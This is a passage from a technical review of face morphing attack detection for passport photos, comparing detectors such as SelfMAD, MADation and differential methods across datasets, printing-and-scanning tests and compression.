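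Colbois and Marcel built theirs with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the features of genuine photos as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The probability density of a feature list x is

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where each N is one cloud with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights π add up to 1. Training fits the clouds to genuine photos. A new photo that lies far from all of them has a low p(x), and the detector treats it as a morph.

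On FRGC, this gave an EER below 1% for all three families when used with features from DNADet, a model trained to recognise how an image patch had been blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. A linear classifier on the same features, trained on one family and tested on another, did worse in five of the six combinations, with EERs of up to 9.8%.

On FFHQ, the one-class version with DNADet features had EERs of 27% to 33%. CLIP features gave the best overall one-class results, with EERs of 14.5% for landmark morphs, 4.8% for GAN morphs and 27.7% for diffusion morphs, but a linear classifier on the same features did better on every family, even when it had trained on a different one. One-class detection therefore does better than a classifier when the genuine photos are very alike, as they might be in a country with a single strict photo standard. When the photos vary, the clouds of genuine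 photos have to be so broad that many morphs fall inside them. The one exception on FFHQ was the one-class detector with AIM features, which had an EER of 7.2% on diffusion morphs, lower than any classifier trained on other families, though its EER on GAN morphs was 56.1%.

These detectors also depended partly on morphs, because Colbois and Marcel chose the number and shape of the clouds that worked best on validation data that included morphs. A developer without any morphs would have to choose these settings another way, and might choose worse ones.

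Deciding what counts as unusual is similarly difficult. In *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection*, Fang, Boutros and Damer (2022) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. They used large collections of face photos that might contain some manipulated ones, and gave less weight to suspicious examples during training. The network rebuilds morphs better than genuine photos, even though it has little experience of morphs. Colbois and Marcel point out that another reconstruction detector, built on a diffusion model, rebuilds morphs worse than genuine photos. Somebody therefore has to look at a few morphs to find out whether a good or a bad reconstruction is suspicious, and a future morphing tool could reverse the answer.

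### A competition with synthetic faces

Training on morphs of real people also raises a privacy problem, because many of those people never agreed to it. *Privacy-Friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors* (Damer, Fontanillo López and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMDD, a dataset of computer-generated faces of nonexistent people. Its training part has 25,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, which serve as the "genuine" photos, and 15,000 morphs of other generated faces. One landmark tool, a public script that uses the OpenCV library, made all the morphs.

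*SYN-MAD 2022* (Huber, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition of the same name that allowed only SMDD as training data. Six teams submitted seven valid detectors. Each team also had to submit a program that retrained its detector from scratch, so that the organisers could check that it had used no other data. The organisers tested the detectors offline on their own test set, MAD22, without telling the teams which morphing tools or photographs it contained.

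MAD22 has 4,483 morphs of real people from FRLL. The organisers chose 1,000 pairs of similar faces and morphed them with five tools: the OpenCV script from the training set, two other landmark tools (FaceMorpher and WebMorph) and two GAN tools (MIPGAN-I and MIPGAN-II). The training set used generated faces, so the competition changed the source photographs as well as the tool.

*MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025) lists results for most of the entries. MorphHRNet, the best entry on several tools, had EERs of about 6% on OpenCV and FaceMorpher, 10% on WebMorph and MIPGAN-II, and 15% on MIPGAN-I. Having trained on a tool helps a detector little if the test faces differ from the training faces. Con-Text Net A trained only on OpenCV morphs, yet its EER was 17.5% on OpenCV and 0% on FaceMorpher, which it had never seen.

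These results look better than they are for two reasons. The organisers ranked the entries by their miss rate at a false alarm rate of 20%, which would mean wrongly stopping one honest applicant in five. At a false alarm rate of 1%, MorphHRNet missed 67% of the OpenCV morphs and 90% of those from WebMorph. MorphHRNet's developers had also used another set of FRLL morphs to choose which version of their detector to submit, and the hidden test used the same photographs, though they couldn't have known that.

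SMDD has since become a common starting point. Because later detectors use the same training photos, it is easier to compare their methods.

### Adapting CLIP with a small add-on

MADation, the detector by Caldeira and colleagues, lets CLIP adapt to morphs a little. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them:

W = W₀ + γBA.

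W₀ is one of CLIP's original weight matrices, γ is a constant, and training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. MADation gives B two columns and A two rows, so together they contain 3,072. The correction can make CLIP more sensitive to signs of morphing, but it is too small to replace what CLIP learned from its original training images.

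Caldeira and colleagues trained several versions of their detector on SMDD and tested them on MAD22 and MorDIFF. With the smaller of two CLIP models, the average EER was 42.7% when they only used CLIP to check whether a picture matched the words "face image morphing attack". It was 21.5% with a classifier on unchanged CLIP features and 11.9% when they adapted CLIP with LoRA. The same network trained from scratch on SMDD had an EER of 22.1%, so both CLIP's pretraining and the adaptation evidently helped.

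The average EER combines very different results for individual tools: 0% for FaceMorpher, 1.1% for MorDIFF, 3.9% for OpenCV, 10.8% for WebMorph, 22.2% for MIPGAN-II and 33.4% for MIPGAN-I.

Newer detectors continue this approach. *XSA-MAD* (2026) adapts CLIP in two stages. *R-FLoRA* (2026) keeps the vision model frozen and guides the components added to it with measurements of fine image detail, where blending tends to leave traces.

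### Training on simulated traces

SelfMAD, by Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues (2025), in *SelfMAD*, trains on no real morphs. It takes genuine photos and damages them in ways that resemble morphing. The training works like this:

1. It starts with one of the 25,000 "genuine" faces in SMDD and makes a copy with slightly different colours, brightness or sharpness. Both pictures carry the label "genuine", so the classifier learns to ignore ordinary differences in quality.
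2. It shifts, stretches and rescales the copy a little, then blends it with the original. The copy contributes between an eighth and a half of the result, and the blending covers either the whole face or selected parts such as the eyes and mouth. The picture still shows one person, but it has the doubled edges of a landmark morph. Its label is "morph".
3. To imitate a GAN or diffusion model, it draws a random pattern, such as a grid, checkerboard or set of stripes. A Fourier transform breaks both the pattern and the blended face into waves of different fineness. SelfMAD mixes some of the pattern's wave strengths into those of the face and converts the result back into a picture. The label is again "morph".
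4. An ordinary image classifier trains on all four kinds of picture.

Every simulated morph shows the same face as its genuine counterpart, so the classifier has to tell them apart by the damage rather than by which people or cameras appear in each group.

Ivanovska and colleagues tested SelfMAD on 14 sets of morphs and reported an average EER of 5.6%. Fang and colleagues' autoencoder averaged 15.8% on the same sets, and the best detector trained on real or synthetic morphs averaged 16.7%.

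SelfMAD and MADation both used SMDD and were tested on FRLL-Morphs, a set of morphs made with five tools, so their results there can be compared directly. The table also includes IDistill, a 2023 detector trained more conventionally on SMDD's morphs, with help from a network that had learned facial identity from genuine photos. The MADation column is for the smaller CLIP model.

| Morphing tool | MADation | SelfMAD | IDistill |
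|---|---|---|---|
| AMSL (landmark) | 3.85% | 0.99% | 4.00% |
| FaceMorpher (landmark) | 1.35% | 0.00% | 2.05% |
| OpenCV (landmark) | 2.97% | 0.00% | 2.46% |
| WebMorph (landmark) | 3.42% | 3.45% | 4.01% |
| StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 17.21% | 10.34% | 1.96% |
| Average | 5.76% | 2.96% | 2.90% |

SelfMAD is better than MADation on four of the five tools, but IDistill has almost the same average as SelfMAD and does not do badly on any of the tools. SelfMAD's large lead in its own paper depends partly on which detectors it was compared with and how well they were trained. For example, MixFaceNet trained on SMDD has an EER of 38.9% on the StyleGAN2 morphs in that paper, where Ivanovska and colleagues trained it themselves, but 9.0% in the earlier results quoted by Caldeira and colleagues.

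The results for Zhang's vision transformer don't belong in this table because that detector was trained on real faces and morphs from one tool at a time, then tested on other morphs. Its average of about 16% comes from a harder training setup but easier, familiar photographs.

SelfMAD and MADation are both weakest on StyleGAN2 morphs, and SMDD may be part of the reason. Its "genuine" faces come from StyleGAN2, so a detector trained on them learns to treat that GAN's traces as normal. Two other results fit this explanation. The larger CLIP model's EER on MIPGAN-I rose from 18.9% before training on SMDD to 20.3% after. A simple measure of picture quality, which did poorly overall, beat SelfMAD on all three sets of StyleGAN2 morphs. But IDistill was trained on the same faces and has an EER of only 2%, so SMDD can't be the whole explanation.

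### When nobody simulated the trace

SelfMAD is based on the hope that all morphing tools leave traces of a few general kinds, so that a classifier trained on simulated traces of those kinds will also catch future tools. This can work only if a new tool leaves a kind of trace that the training data simulates.

Ivanovska and colleagues partly tested this by training one version of SelfMAD with blending alone, without the frequency patterns. Its average EER was 7.1%, not much worse than the full version's 5.6%. But on morphs from Greedy-DiM, a diffusion tool, its EER was 26%. When allowed one type of error on 10% of pictures, it made the other type on 90%. Adding frequency patterns reduced that second rate to 28%. Greedy-DiM morphs apparently contain little of the damage that blending causes, and a developer who had considered only blending would have missed most of them at a usable threshold.

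The full version's published EER of 7.6% on Greedy-DiM can't be right if the 28% error rate is. Moving the threshold raises one error rate and lowers the other, so two rates that are equal at 7.6% cannot both be higher, at 10% and 28%, at another threshold. If the 28% is correct, the EER must be between 10% and 28%. This affects the overall result, because almost all the benefit of the frequency patterns comes from this one tool. Averaged over the other 13 sets, the EER was 5.6% without the patterns and 5.5% with them.

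Adding the patterns made detection worse on morphs from some tools, even though the patterns were meant to imitate the traces that GANs and diffusion models leave. The EER rose from 8% to 16% on one set of StyleGAN2 morphs, and from 2% to 6% on morphs from the diffusion tool Morph-PIPE. A simulated trace may be of the right general kind and still differ from the one a particular tool leaves.

A version trained with frequency patterns alone had an average EER of 66%. Its EER on Morph-PIPE was 98%, which means its scores for morphs and real photos were almost completely reversed. It had probably learned that extra fine pattern means "fake", while these morphs had less fine pattern than a camera photo. Anyone simulating a morphing tool's traces has to guess whether the tool adds or removes fine pattern, as well as what kind of trace it leaves.

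SBI, an older detector of face swaps in videos, supports the same point. Like SelfMAD, it trains on pictures blended with altered copies of themselves, but its blending imitates a face pasted into another picture. Its average EER on the 14 sets of morphs was 27.6%, about five times SelfMAD's.

None of the 14 sets was entirely new to SelfMAD's designers. They knew the published morphing tools and chose traces that earlier research had linked to such methods. They also tried four classifier networks and reported the one that did best on the test sets. Although the classifier was trained without real morphs, its results are therefore likely to be somewhat better than they would be on a tool invented later.

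### Diffusion morphs differ from each other

Detector papers from the past two years often report results on diffusion morphs, usually from MorDIFF. These morphs are fairly easy to detect. MADation had an EER of 1.1% on them, compared with 10.8% on morphs from WebMorph, a landmark-based tool. *FD-MAD*, which measures a picture's frequency spectrum, found that diffusion morphs form a tight group well away from the genuine photos. Across the detectors it compared, WebMorph's morphs were the hardest to detect.

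Greedy-DiM morphs are much harder to detect than MorDIFF morphs. The Inception detector, trained on SMDD, has a published EER of 5.3% on MorDIFF. When Ivanovska and colleagues trained the same type of detector on the same data, its EER was 56.9% on Greedy-DiM and 11.9% on Morph-PIPE, another diffusion tool. Some of the difference may come from the separate training runs, but hardly all of it. Good results on MorDIFF are therefore compatible with Kiran Raja's view in 2026 that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect, because the difficulty depends on the diffusion tool.

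### Retraining as new tools appear

A laboratory can also wait for each new tool, make morphs with it and add them to the training set. The laboratory then doesn't have to guess what traces the tool will leave, and detectors are usually very good at spotting morphs made with tools they were trained on, as NIST's results also show.

If a neural network detector continues training on new morphs alone, it may stop recognising morphs from older tools. The network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, which change to fit the new morphs, and the training doesn't penalise new mistakes on the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An attacker could then evade the detector by going back to an old landmark tool.

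Experiments by Colbois and Marcel give an idea of how bad forgetting could get. On FFHQ, MixFaceNet had an EER of 6.7% on landmark morphs when it was trained on all the morph families, and 26.2% when it was trained only on diffusion morphs. They trained each version separately, so the second hadn't forgotten anything, but its error rate is roughly what one would expect if an update on diffusion morphs had erased everything the detector had learned about other tools.

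The simplest remedy is to keep the old morphs and train on everything each time. This takes little computation with features from a frozen model such as CLIP, because the laboratory can store the features of every photo and refit only the linear classifier. The frozen model doesn't change, but the new classifier may still make more errors on an old tool's morphs in order to catch a new tool's. Add-ons like those in MADation adapt the model while leaving its original weights intact, but an add-on that keeps training on new morphs alone can get worse at detecting old ones.

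Keeping every photo of a real person can be a legal problem. Huber and colleagues note that European privacy law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, which makes large face collections hard to maintain. Synthetic faces avoid this problem, and a laboratory can run them through each new morphing tool to produce thousands of training morphs.

Training a detector on a tool's morphs works only if the laboratory can obtain the tool. If the police seize three morphs made with an unknown program, the detector has very little to train on. An analyst could study them and simulate their traces on genuine photos, as SelfMAD does, but someone would first have to notice that the three photos were morphs.

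## Printing and scanning the same photographs

A detector can miss morphed photos that have been printed and scanned, even if it was trained on morphs from the same tool. Where passport offices accept printed photos, the detector receives only a scan. Testing the same photographs before and after printing and scanning keeps the people and the morphing tools the same, so any change in the error rates must come from the printer, the paper, the scanner or the handling in between.

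### What paper does to a picture

A printer builds its colours from a fine pattern of ink dots. The paper scatters light, which blurs neighbouring dots together. The scanner then measures the reflected light on a new grid of pixels, and its sensor adds noise. Paper texture also leaves marks. Neddo, Blasingame and Liu (2024) warn in *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* that careless scanning can leave reflections of the scanner's lamp in dark areas such as the pupils.

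Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, use a formula from 1999 to imitate the whole process:

Ĩ = K[I ∗ τ₁ + (I ∗ τ₂)·N₁]·s.

I is the original picture and Ĩ is the scan. The first term blurs the picture, where τ₁ is the combined blur of the printer and scanner, and the star replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The second term adds random noise N₁, which τ₂ makes strongest near edges. The factor s is the scanner's pixel grid. K changes brightness and colour and adds more noise. With Ferrara and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the noise, K turns a brightness of v into 15.5·√(v − 20) + 20. On a scale from 0 to 255, a mid-grey of 128 becomes a lighter 181.

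Blur probably causes most of the loss of morphing traces. Ferrara and colleagues approximate it with two small blurs, one for the printer and one for the scanner, each three pixels wide. Together, these leave about 3% of the contrast in a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but 99% in a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels. Broken edges and the regular patterns left by GANs are mostly fine detail, so the blur weakens them while largely preserving the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes.

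Face recognition software can work without most of a photograph's fine detail. The three systems that Neddo and colleagues tested all use faces of only 112 by 112 pixels. Printing can therefore hide the traces of morphing while the picture still resembles both contributors.

Printing and scanning also add dots and noise to genuine photos, so a detector that has learned to treat additional fine patterns as a sign of a fake may start flagging those photos.

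### Eight detectors before and after

Paulo and colleagues carried out the largest public comparison of this kind. They combined the photographs from the SYN-MAD competition with morphs from the diffusion tool MorDIFF, for a total of 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs from six tools. They printed every picture on glossy photo paper with one Xerox printer and scanned the prints on two Konica Minolta office scanners, at 300 and 600 dots per inch (dpi). Software then straightened the scans and cropped them in the same way as the digital files. The team calls the resulting test set MAD22-PS.

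All eight detectors in the study were trained only on digital images and were not retrained or adjusted. On scans from the first scanner at 600 dpi, their average EER rose from 11.00% to 41.85%.

| Detector | Average EER, digital | Average EER, scanned | Lowest and highest EER by tool, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% | 0.5–26% |
| Inception | 9.66% | 31.25% | 3–49% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% | 6–90% |
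| MADation, larger model | 11.95% | 35.59% | 24–52% |
| MixFaceNet | 12.83% | 36.83% | 7–85% |
| MADation, smaller model | 11.89% | 53.56% | 6–89% |
| PCA-MAD | 26.82% | 60.03% | 38–72% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% | 27–100% |

Good results on digital files did not reliably carry over to scans. SelfMAD++ and FD-MAD were the two best detectors on the digital files, but on the scans SelfMAD++ ranked first and FD-MAD ranked last. FD-MAD relies on a face's frequency spectrum, which the ink dots and the scanner's resampling change directly.

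The morphing tool also made a large difference. Averaged over the eight detectors, the EER on OpenCV's landmark morphs rose from 9% for digital files to 23% after printing and scanning. It rose from 15% to 37% on WebMorph's morphs, from 0.7% to 26% on FaceMorpher's, and from 17–18% to 52–53% on those from the two MIPGAN tools. On MorDIFF's morphs it rose from 6% to 61%, so an office that tested its detector only on the digital versions would have greatly underestimated the problem.

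Scanning at a lower resolution made almost no difference on average. The average EER was 41.72% at 300 dpi, and the second scanner gave 39.0% at 600 dpi and 39.8% at 300 dpi. Buying a better scanner is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Some individual results changed much more, in both directions. MixFaceNet's EER on MIPGAN-I morphs fell from 43% at 600 dpi to 28% at 300 dpi, while Inception's on WebMorph rose from 31% to 43%.

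All the prints came from one printer and one kind of paper, so the study can't show how much the choice of printer or paper affects the results. The prints were also large, at 70 by 100 millimetres. Some scans in the European SOTAMD database have the dimensions of a 35 by 45 millimetre photo, less than a quarter of the area. At the same resolution, a print that small yields far fewer pixels, so the results for ordinary passport photos could be worse.

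### The morphs still match both people

Paulo and colleagues also ran the scanned morphs through the four face recognition systems that the digital ones had fooled. At the same setting of 1 false match in 100, between 93.5% and 100% of the morphs scanned at 600 dpi matched both contributors, about the same as before printing.

With a stricter setting of 1 in 1,000, some morphs were more successful after printing and scanning. ArcFace, one of the four systems, accepted 71% of the digital MIPGAN-II morphs and 89% of the scanned ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away unnatural detail that had reduced the resemblance. Another possibility is that scanning raises the similarity scores of all pairs of faces, including pairs of strangers. The team set the thresholds on an older collection of ordinary digital photos and did not check how often the systems confuse different people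 on scans, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Neddo and colleagues found a less consistent effect in a similar test of three systems. The largest increase they report in morphs' success rate after printing is 8.48% in relative terms, from 82% to 89% in one combination of tool, photographs and software. In another combination, the rate fell from 43% to 28%. Printing doesn't reliably strengthen the attack, but it rarely weakens it enough to protect a border gate.

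### How much of the signal is gone

The average EER of 41.85% reflects both lost signal and reversed scores. In 15 of the study's 48 combinations of detector and morphing tool, the EER on the 600 dpi scans was above 50%. If somebody could reverse the scores in exactly those 15 cases, the average would fall to 23.8%.

Of the increase of 31 percentage points, roughly 13 come from genuine photos and morphs becoming harder to tell apart, and 18 from scores that still separate them but in the wrong direction. An office can't correct for this without knowing the tool, but 23.8% is a more encouraging starting point than 41.85% for someone designing a new detector.

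FD-MAD's scores were completely reversed for three tools, so morphs and genuine photos must still differ very clearly in those scans. Something other than morphing may cause the difference. For example, if the morphs had been slightly softer than the genuine photos before printing, that could have separated them just as well.

The results for SelfMAD++ are better evidence that usable traces survive. This successor to SelfMAD also trains on simulated traces of morphing. On scans, its average EER was 3.4% for five of the six tools, but its EER for WebMorph rose from 6% to 26%. It kept the scores in the right order for all six. Paulo and colleagues think that training on general traces helped. That is plausible, but SelfMAD++ also uses a large pretrained vision model, and the study doesn't test the two separately.

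Features from pretrained models can be enough to detect many printed and scanned morphs. Colbois and Marcel printed photographs from the FRGC collection at 35 by 35 millimetres, scanned them at 300 dpi and tested classifiers trained only on digital morphs. With features from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, the EER was between 5.6% and 8.9% on landmark, MIPGAN and MorDIFF morphs, although the classifier had not trained on MIPGAN morphs. With CLIP features, it was 4% to 15%. MixFaceNet, which had made no errors on digital FRGC morphs, had EERs of 22% to 50% on the printed and scanned ones.

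DNADet, which had worked well for one-class detection on FRGC, did badly here, with EERs of up to 60.5%. Colbois and Marcel suspect that its training on degraded pictures makes it treat scans as a different kind of picture. This test had 2,304 genuine photos and used a different printer and scanner, so MAD22-PS is not the only dataset where some signal survives printing and scanning. However, the task was easier because the genuine photos and landmark morphs came from the same collection as the training data.

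An office would need a miss rate at a threshold fixed in advance, and none of these figures is one. MAD22-PS is also too small to test strict thresholds. One false alarm among its 204 genuine photos is 0.49%, so it can't measure the 0.3% rate at which NIST now compares detectors. Even a detector that flagged none of the 204 could have an underlying false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

### Missed morphs or false alarms

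A detector that fails on scans can flag too many genuine photos or pass morphs. Officials will notice the false alarms within days because they have to deal with them, but the missed morphs may go unnoticed.

NIST's 2020 test suggested that false alarms are the main problem with scanned photographs. Ngan and colleagues printed and scanned 61 morphs made with the University of Bologna's software and 64 of the genuine portraits used to make them. They gave the detectors a label identifying the photos as scans. The table compares each detector's results on these scans with its results on digital pictures from the same source, both at its built-in threshold.

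| Detector | False alarms, digital | False alarms, scanned | Misses, digital | Misses, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, version 1 | 78% | 54% | 2% | 2% |
| Norway, version 2 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Darmstadt, texture, version 1 | 36% | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Darmstadt, texture, version 2 | 47% | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Darmstadt, learned texture filters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Darmstadt, Laplace | 3% | 38% | 45% | 46% |
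| Darmstadt, sensor noise, version 1 | 88% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Darmstadt, sensor noise, version 2 | 5% | 87% | 51% | 33% |
| Bologna | 64% | 5% | 0% | 49% |

Seven of the nine detectors flagged more than half of the scanned genuine portraits. Three of those seven had already flagged most of the same portraits as digital files, so scanning does not explain all of these errors. Scanning most clearly affected the second Norwegian detector, which classified every digital picture as genuine but flagged three-quarters of the genuine scans and all of the scanned morphs.

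Bologna's detector, by contrast, did worse on scans. It caught all the digital morphs but missed 49% after they were printed and scanned. Ferrara and colleagues, who built it, explain that they had chosen one network for digital photos and another for scans, and the label presumably determined which one the software used. The two rates therefore come from different networks and don't show how much the printing itself contributed, though NIST's report treats the difference as the effect of printing.

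Ferrara and colleagues' own experiments also produced false alarms. They trained AlexNet, a network for classifying ordinary pictures, on digital morphs and tested it on scans of 130 genuine photos and 100 morphs. It classified 43.5% of the scans correctly, or 100 out of 230, which is the result it would get by calling every picture a morph. The published scores for genuine photos and morphs do cluster at the morph end of the scale. Scanning had moved nearly all the scores past the threshold, but they still contained some information, since the network's EER on these scans was 28.7%.

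In a case like this, choosing a new threshold on scanned photos would help a lot, except with FD-MAD, whose scores are in the wrong order. Paulo and colleagues report that FD-MAD misses more morphs after printing, but they give no miss rate at a fixed threshold to confirm it.

Neddo and colleagues describe a NIST test with thousands of scanned pictures, in which some detectors flagged most genuine scans, while others rarely raised an alarm and missed most morphs. Paulo and colleagues are therefore right to warn against assuming that a detector will fail safely. An office can measure a detector's false alarm rate by running it on scans the office already trusts, but the office has to print and scan some morphs to find out how many the detector misses.

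### Scans from passport-style equipment

The SOTAMD database covers more equipment. Its 1,096 genuine scans and 3,703 scanned morphs went through a dozen or so combinations of printer, scanner and processing, including a document scanner of the kind that passport authorities use. The results that Raja and colleagues report look much less dramatic than those on MAD22-PS:

| What the detector examines | Type | EER, digital | EER, scanned |
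|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture at several scales | Single-image | 31.8% | 54.4% |
| Features from a trained image network | Single-image | 39.0% | 37.1% |
| Texture in blocks | Single-image | 41.4% | 43.3% |
| Camera sensor noise | Single-image | 44.8% | 48.0% |
| Face recognition features | Differential | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Face left after undoing the morph | Differential | 14.2% | 17.2% |

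Printing and scanning made only the first single-image detector much worse. The other three already performed so poorly on the digital files that they could hardly get worse. The best differential detector performed well on the digital files and almost as well after printing and scanning, as one would expect if it relies on the identity of the face rather than on fine traces.

SOTAMD does not compare the same photographs before and after printing. People had retouched 61% of the scanned morphs by hand, compared with 28% of the digital ones, so the two groups differ in more than whether they were printed and scanned. MAD22-PS is better for isolating the effect of printing, but SOTAMD is closer to what a passport office receives.

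### Training on scans

The obvious remedy is to include scans in the training data. Printing thousands of photographs is slow, and Neddo and colleagues even wore cotton gloves to keep skin oil off the paper. Ferrara and colleagues instead simulated the scans by applying their formula to 560 genuine photos and 560 morphs. They trained four networks on the digital versions, then briefly on the simulated scans.

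The researchers tested the networks on 130 genuine photos and 100 carefully retouched morphs that a professional photographer had physically printed. The EER of VGG-Face16, a network first trained to recognise faces, fell from 11.3% to 6.1%. With at most 10% of morphs allowed through, its false alarm rate fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. At the built-in threshold, it classified 93.5% of the scans correctly, up from 56.5%. AlexNet's EER fell from 32.7% to 13.9% with the same training.

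Ferrara and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to make its pictures look like the scans in this test set, which gave it an advantage there. On SOTAMD's scans, VGG-Face16, the "trained image network" in the table above, had an EER of 37.1%. Differences between the simulated scans and SOTAMD's equipment can't be the main reason for this poor result, though they may have contributed. New morphing methods and new source photographs were enough to defeat the detector without any printing. The AlexNet version for digital photos had an EER of 1.8% on the team's own digital pictures and 39.0% on SOTAMD's.

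Tapia and colleagues trained software to convert digital pictures into imitation scans pixel by pixel. According to Paulo and colleagues, training detectors on imitation scans like these makes them more robust.

Neddo and colleagues printed and scanned 8,142 morphs and 4,653 genuine photos, then trained the same network three times, once on digital pictures, once on scans and once on both. All the training morphs came from OpenCV. The table gives the share of morphs the network missed at a 1% false alarm rate, with genuine photos from the same channel as the morphs.

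| Test morphs | Trained on digital | Trained on scans | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, digital | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| OpenCV, scanned | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| StyleGAN2, digital | 0.1% | 78% | 0% |
| StyleGAN2, scanned | 97.5% | 9% | 7% |
| Diffusion, digital | 56% | 97% | 92% |
| Diffusion, scanned | 50% | 52% | 7% |

For OpenCV and StyleGAN2, training on both scans and digital files solved most of the problem. When trained on scans alone, the network failed on digital files instead. An office that accepts both paper photos and uploads would need training data from both.

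The results on diffusion morphs are a reason not to rely too much on adding scans to the digital training data. Doing so reduced misses on scanned diffusion morphs from 50% to 7%, but increased misses on digital ones from 56% to 92%. Neddo and colleagues attribute the poor detection of diffusion morphs to training on OpenCV morphs alone. This explains why the network detected them poorly to begin with, but not why adding scans made it worse on digital files.

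All the training and test scans also came from one Canon printer and one Epson scanner. The network may have learned what this pair does to a morph, much as Bologna's detector learned its own university's morphing software. A fairer test would hold out a printer and scanner, as researchers do with morphing tools. MAD22-PS would suit this, since Paulo and colleagues ask developers to train on other scans and use theirs only for testing.

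### Compression

Passport offices usually have to compress a photo to fit it on the passport's chip, and compression can also affect a detector, whether or not the photo was printed.

*Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression* (Marriott, 2025), presented at a NIST conference, reports tests of a single-image detector from the French identity company Idemia. The company was testing its own product, but it used many pictures, about 14,600 from identity documents and 8,000 mugshots. Marriott cropped the faces to 216 by 216 pixels, compressed them in five formats and kept the detector's threshold fixed. The smallest files were 1,100 bytes, small enough to fit in a QR code printed on a document.

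Light compression did not make the detector miss more morphs. Heavy compression increased false alarms, and it increased or reduced the number of morphs caught, depending on the format. Marriott concludes that images of this size should not be compressed below about 20 kilobytes, and that the newer formats AVIF, HEIF and WEBP are preferable to JPEG and JPEG2000. He also concludes that an attacker can't use compression to evade detection, which seems too strong because heavy compression reduced detections in some formats.

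Neither of two simple fixes worked well. Adjusting the threshold to file size hardly stabilised the error rates, and processing the pictures before compression increased false alarms even when the compression step was skipped. Retraining the detector on 1.1-kilobyte AVIF files improved its results on such files, but those results remained far worse than on uncompressed pictures.

The 20-kilobyte limit is a problem for passports. Most of SOTAMD's scans imitate the passport process by compressing the whole photo to at most 15 kilobytes in JPEG2000, one of the two formats Marriott advises against. Several of these photos measure 420 by 540 pixels, which leaves less than a sixth as much data per pixel as Marriott's limit. A plain background compresses easily, so the face loses less detail than this ratio suggests, and other detectors may tolerate more compression than Idemia's. Still, the photo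 a detector reads from the chip may have lost detail twice, first in printing and scanning and then in compression. MAD22-PS tests only the first loss, because Paulo and colleagues stored their scans without lossy compression.

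## Comparing the document photo with a live face

A differential detector works with the face itself, which stays recognisable after printing and compression. It uses the trusted photo to check whether the suspect photo also contains somebody else. Every useful morph must contain a second person, whatever software made it, because a photo that shows only the accomplice won't open the gate for the criminal. A detector that finds the second person should therefore depend less on which morphing tools its developers had.

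### How a second person shows up in the numbers

A face recognition network turns each photo into a vector, often a list of 512 numbers. Training pushes vectors for photos of the same person together and vectors for photos of different people apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

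As a toy example, take two unrelated people whose vectors, a for the accomplice and c for the criminal, have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the morph's vector is an even blend of the two, then

m = (a + c)/√2,

and its similarity to each person is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

*SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) uses AdaFace, a recent face recognition network, with a threshold of 0.331, at which it accepts about 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people. At 0.71, the toy morph would easily match both contributors. But on one set of studio portraits, two genuine photos of the same person scored about 0.90 on average, so 0.71 is also suspiciously low. Real morphs of people from the same set scored even lower against the criminal, averaging between 0.39 and 0.51 depending on the morphing tool.

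An attacker can change the balance between the two faces, but what helps one contributor hurts the other:

| Criminal's share of the blend | Similarity to criminal | Similarity to accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

If the criminal contributes 25% of the morph, the photo matches the accomplice almost perfectly, but the criminal no longer passes the 0.331 threshold. Shares of a picture don't translate exactly into shares of a vector, but tests on real morphs show the same effect. In *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) found that the ArcFace network matched 50% to 93% of morphs made equally from both faces to the criminal, depending on the tool and the photographs. When the criminal contributed a quarter, it matched 2% to 17%.

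If a border agency raised the matching threshold to 0.8, it would turn away honest travellers whose live pictures are poor. Scherhag and colleagues instead subtract one photo's vector from the other's and train a classifier on the result. In the toy example, the difference between the morph and the criminal has a length of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for a genuine pair with a similarity of 0.90. The length gives no information beyond the similarity score, but the classifier can also use the direction of the difference. It can learn which directions come from a smile or a shadow and which suggest another person.

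As with the best detector on SOTAMD, the face recognition network was never trained on morphs, so its vectors should not depend on the flaws of any one morphing tool.

### Training on one tool and testing on another

To test this, Scherhag and colleagues used photographs of about 530 people from each of two collections, FERET and FRGC. They trained on one collection and tested on the other, always with morphs from a single tool in the training set. The live pictures varied in lighting, sharpness and expression, and the team converted them to greyscale because some border gates record that way. These are the EERs with ArcFace vectors on FRGC, the harder of the two:

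| Trained on | FaceFusion | FaceMorpher | OpenCV | UBO-Morpher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceFusion | 6.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| FaceMorpher | 7.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| OpenCV | 6.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| UBO-Morpher | 6.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |

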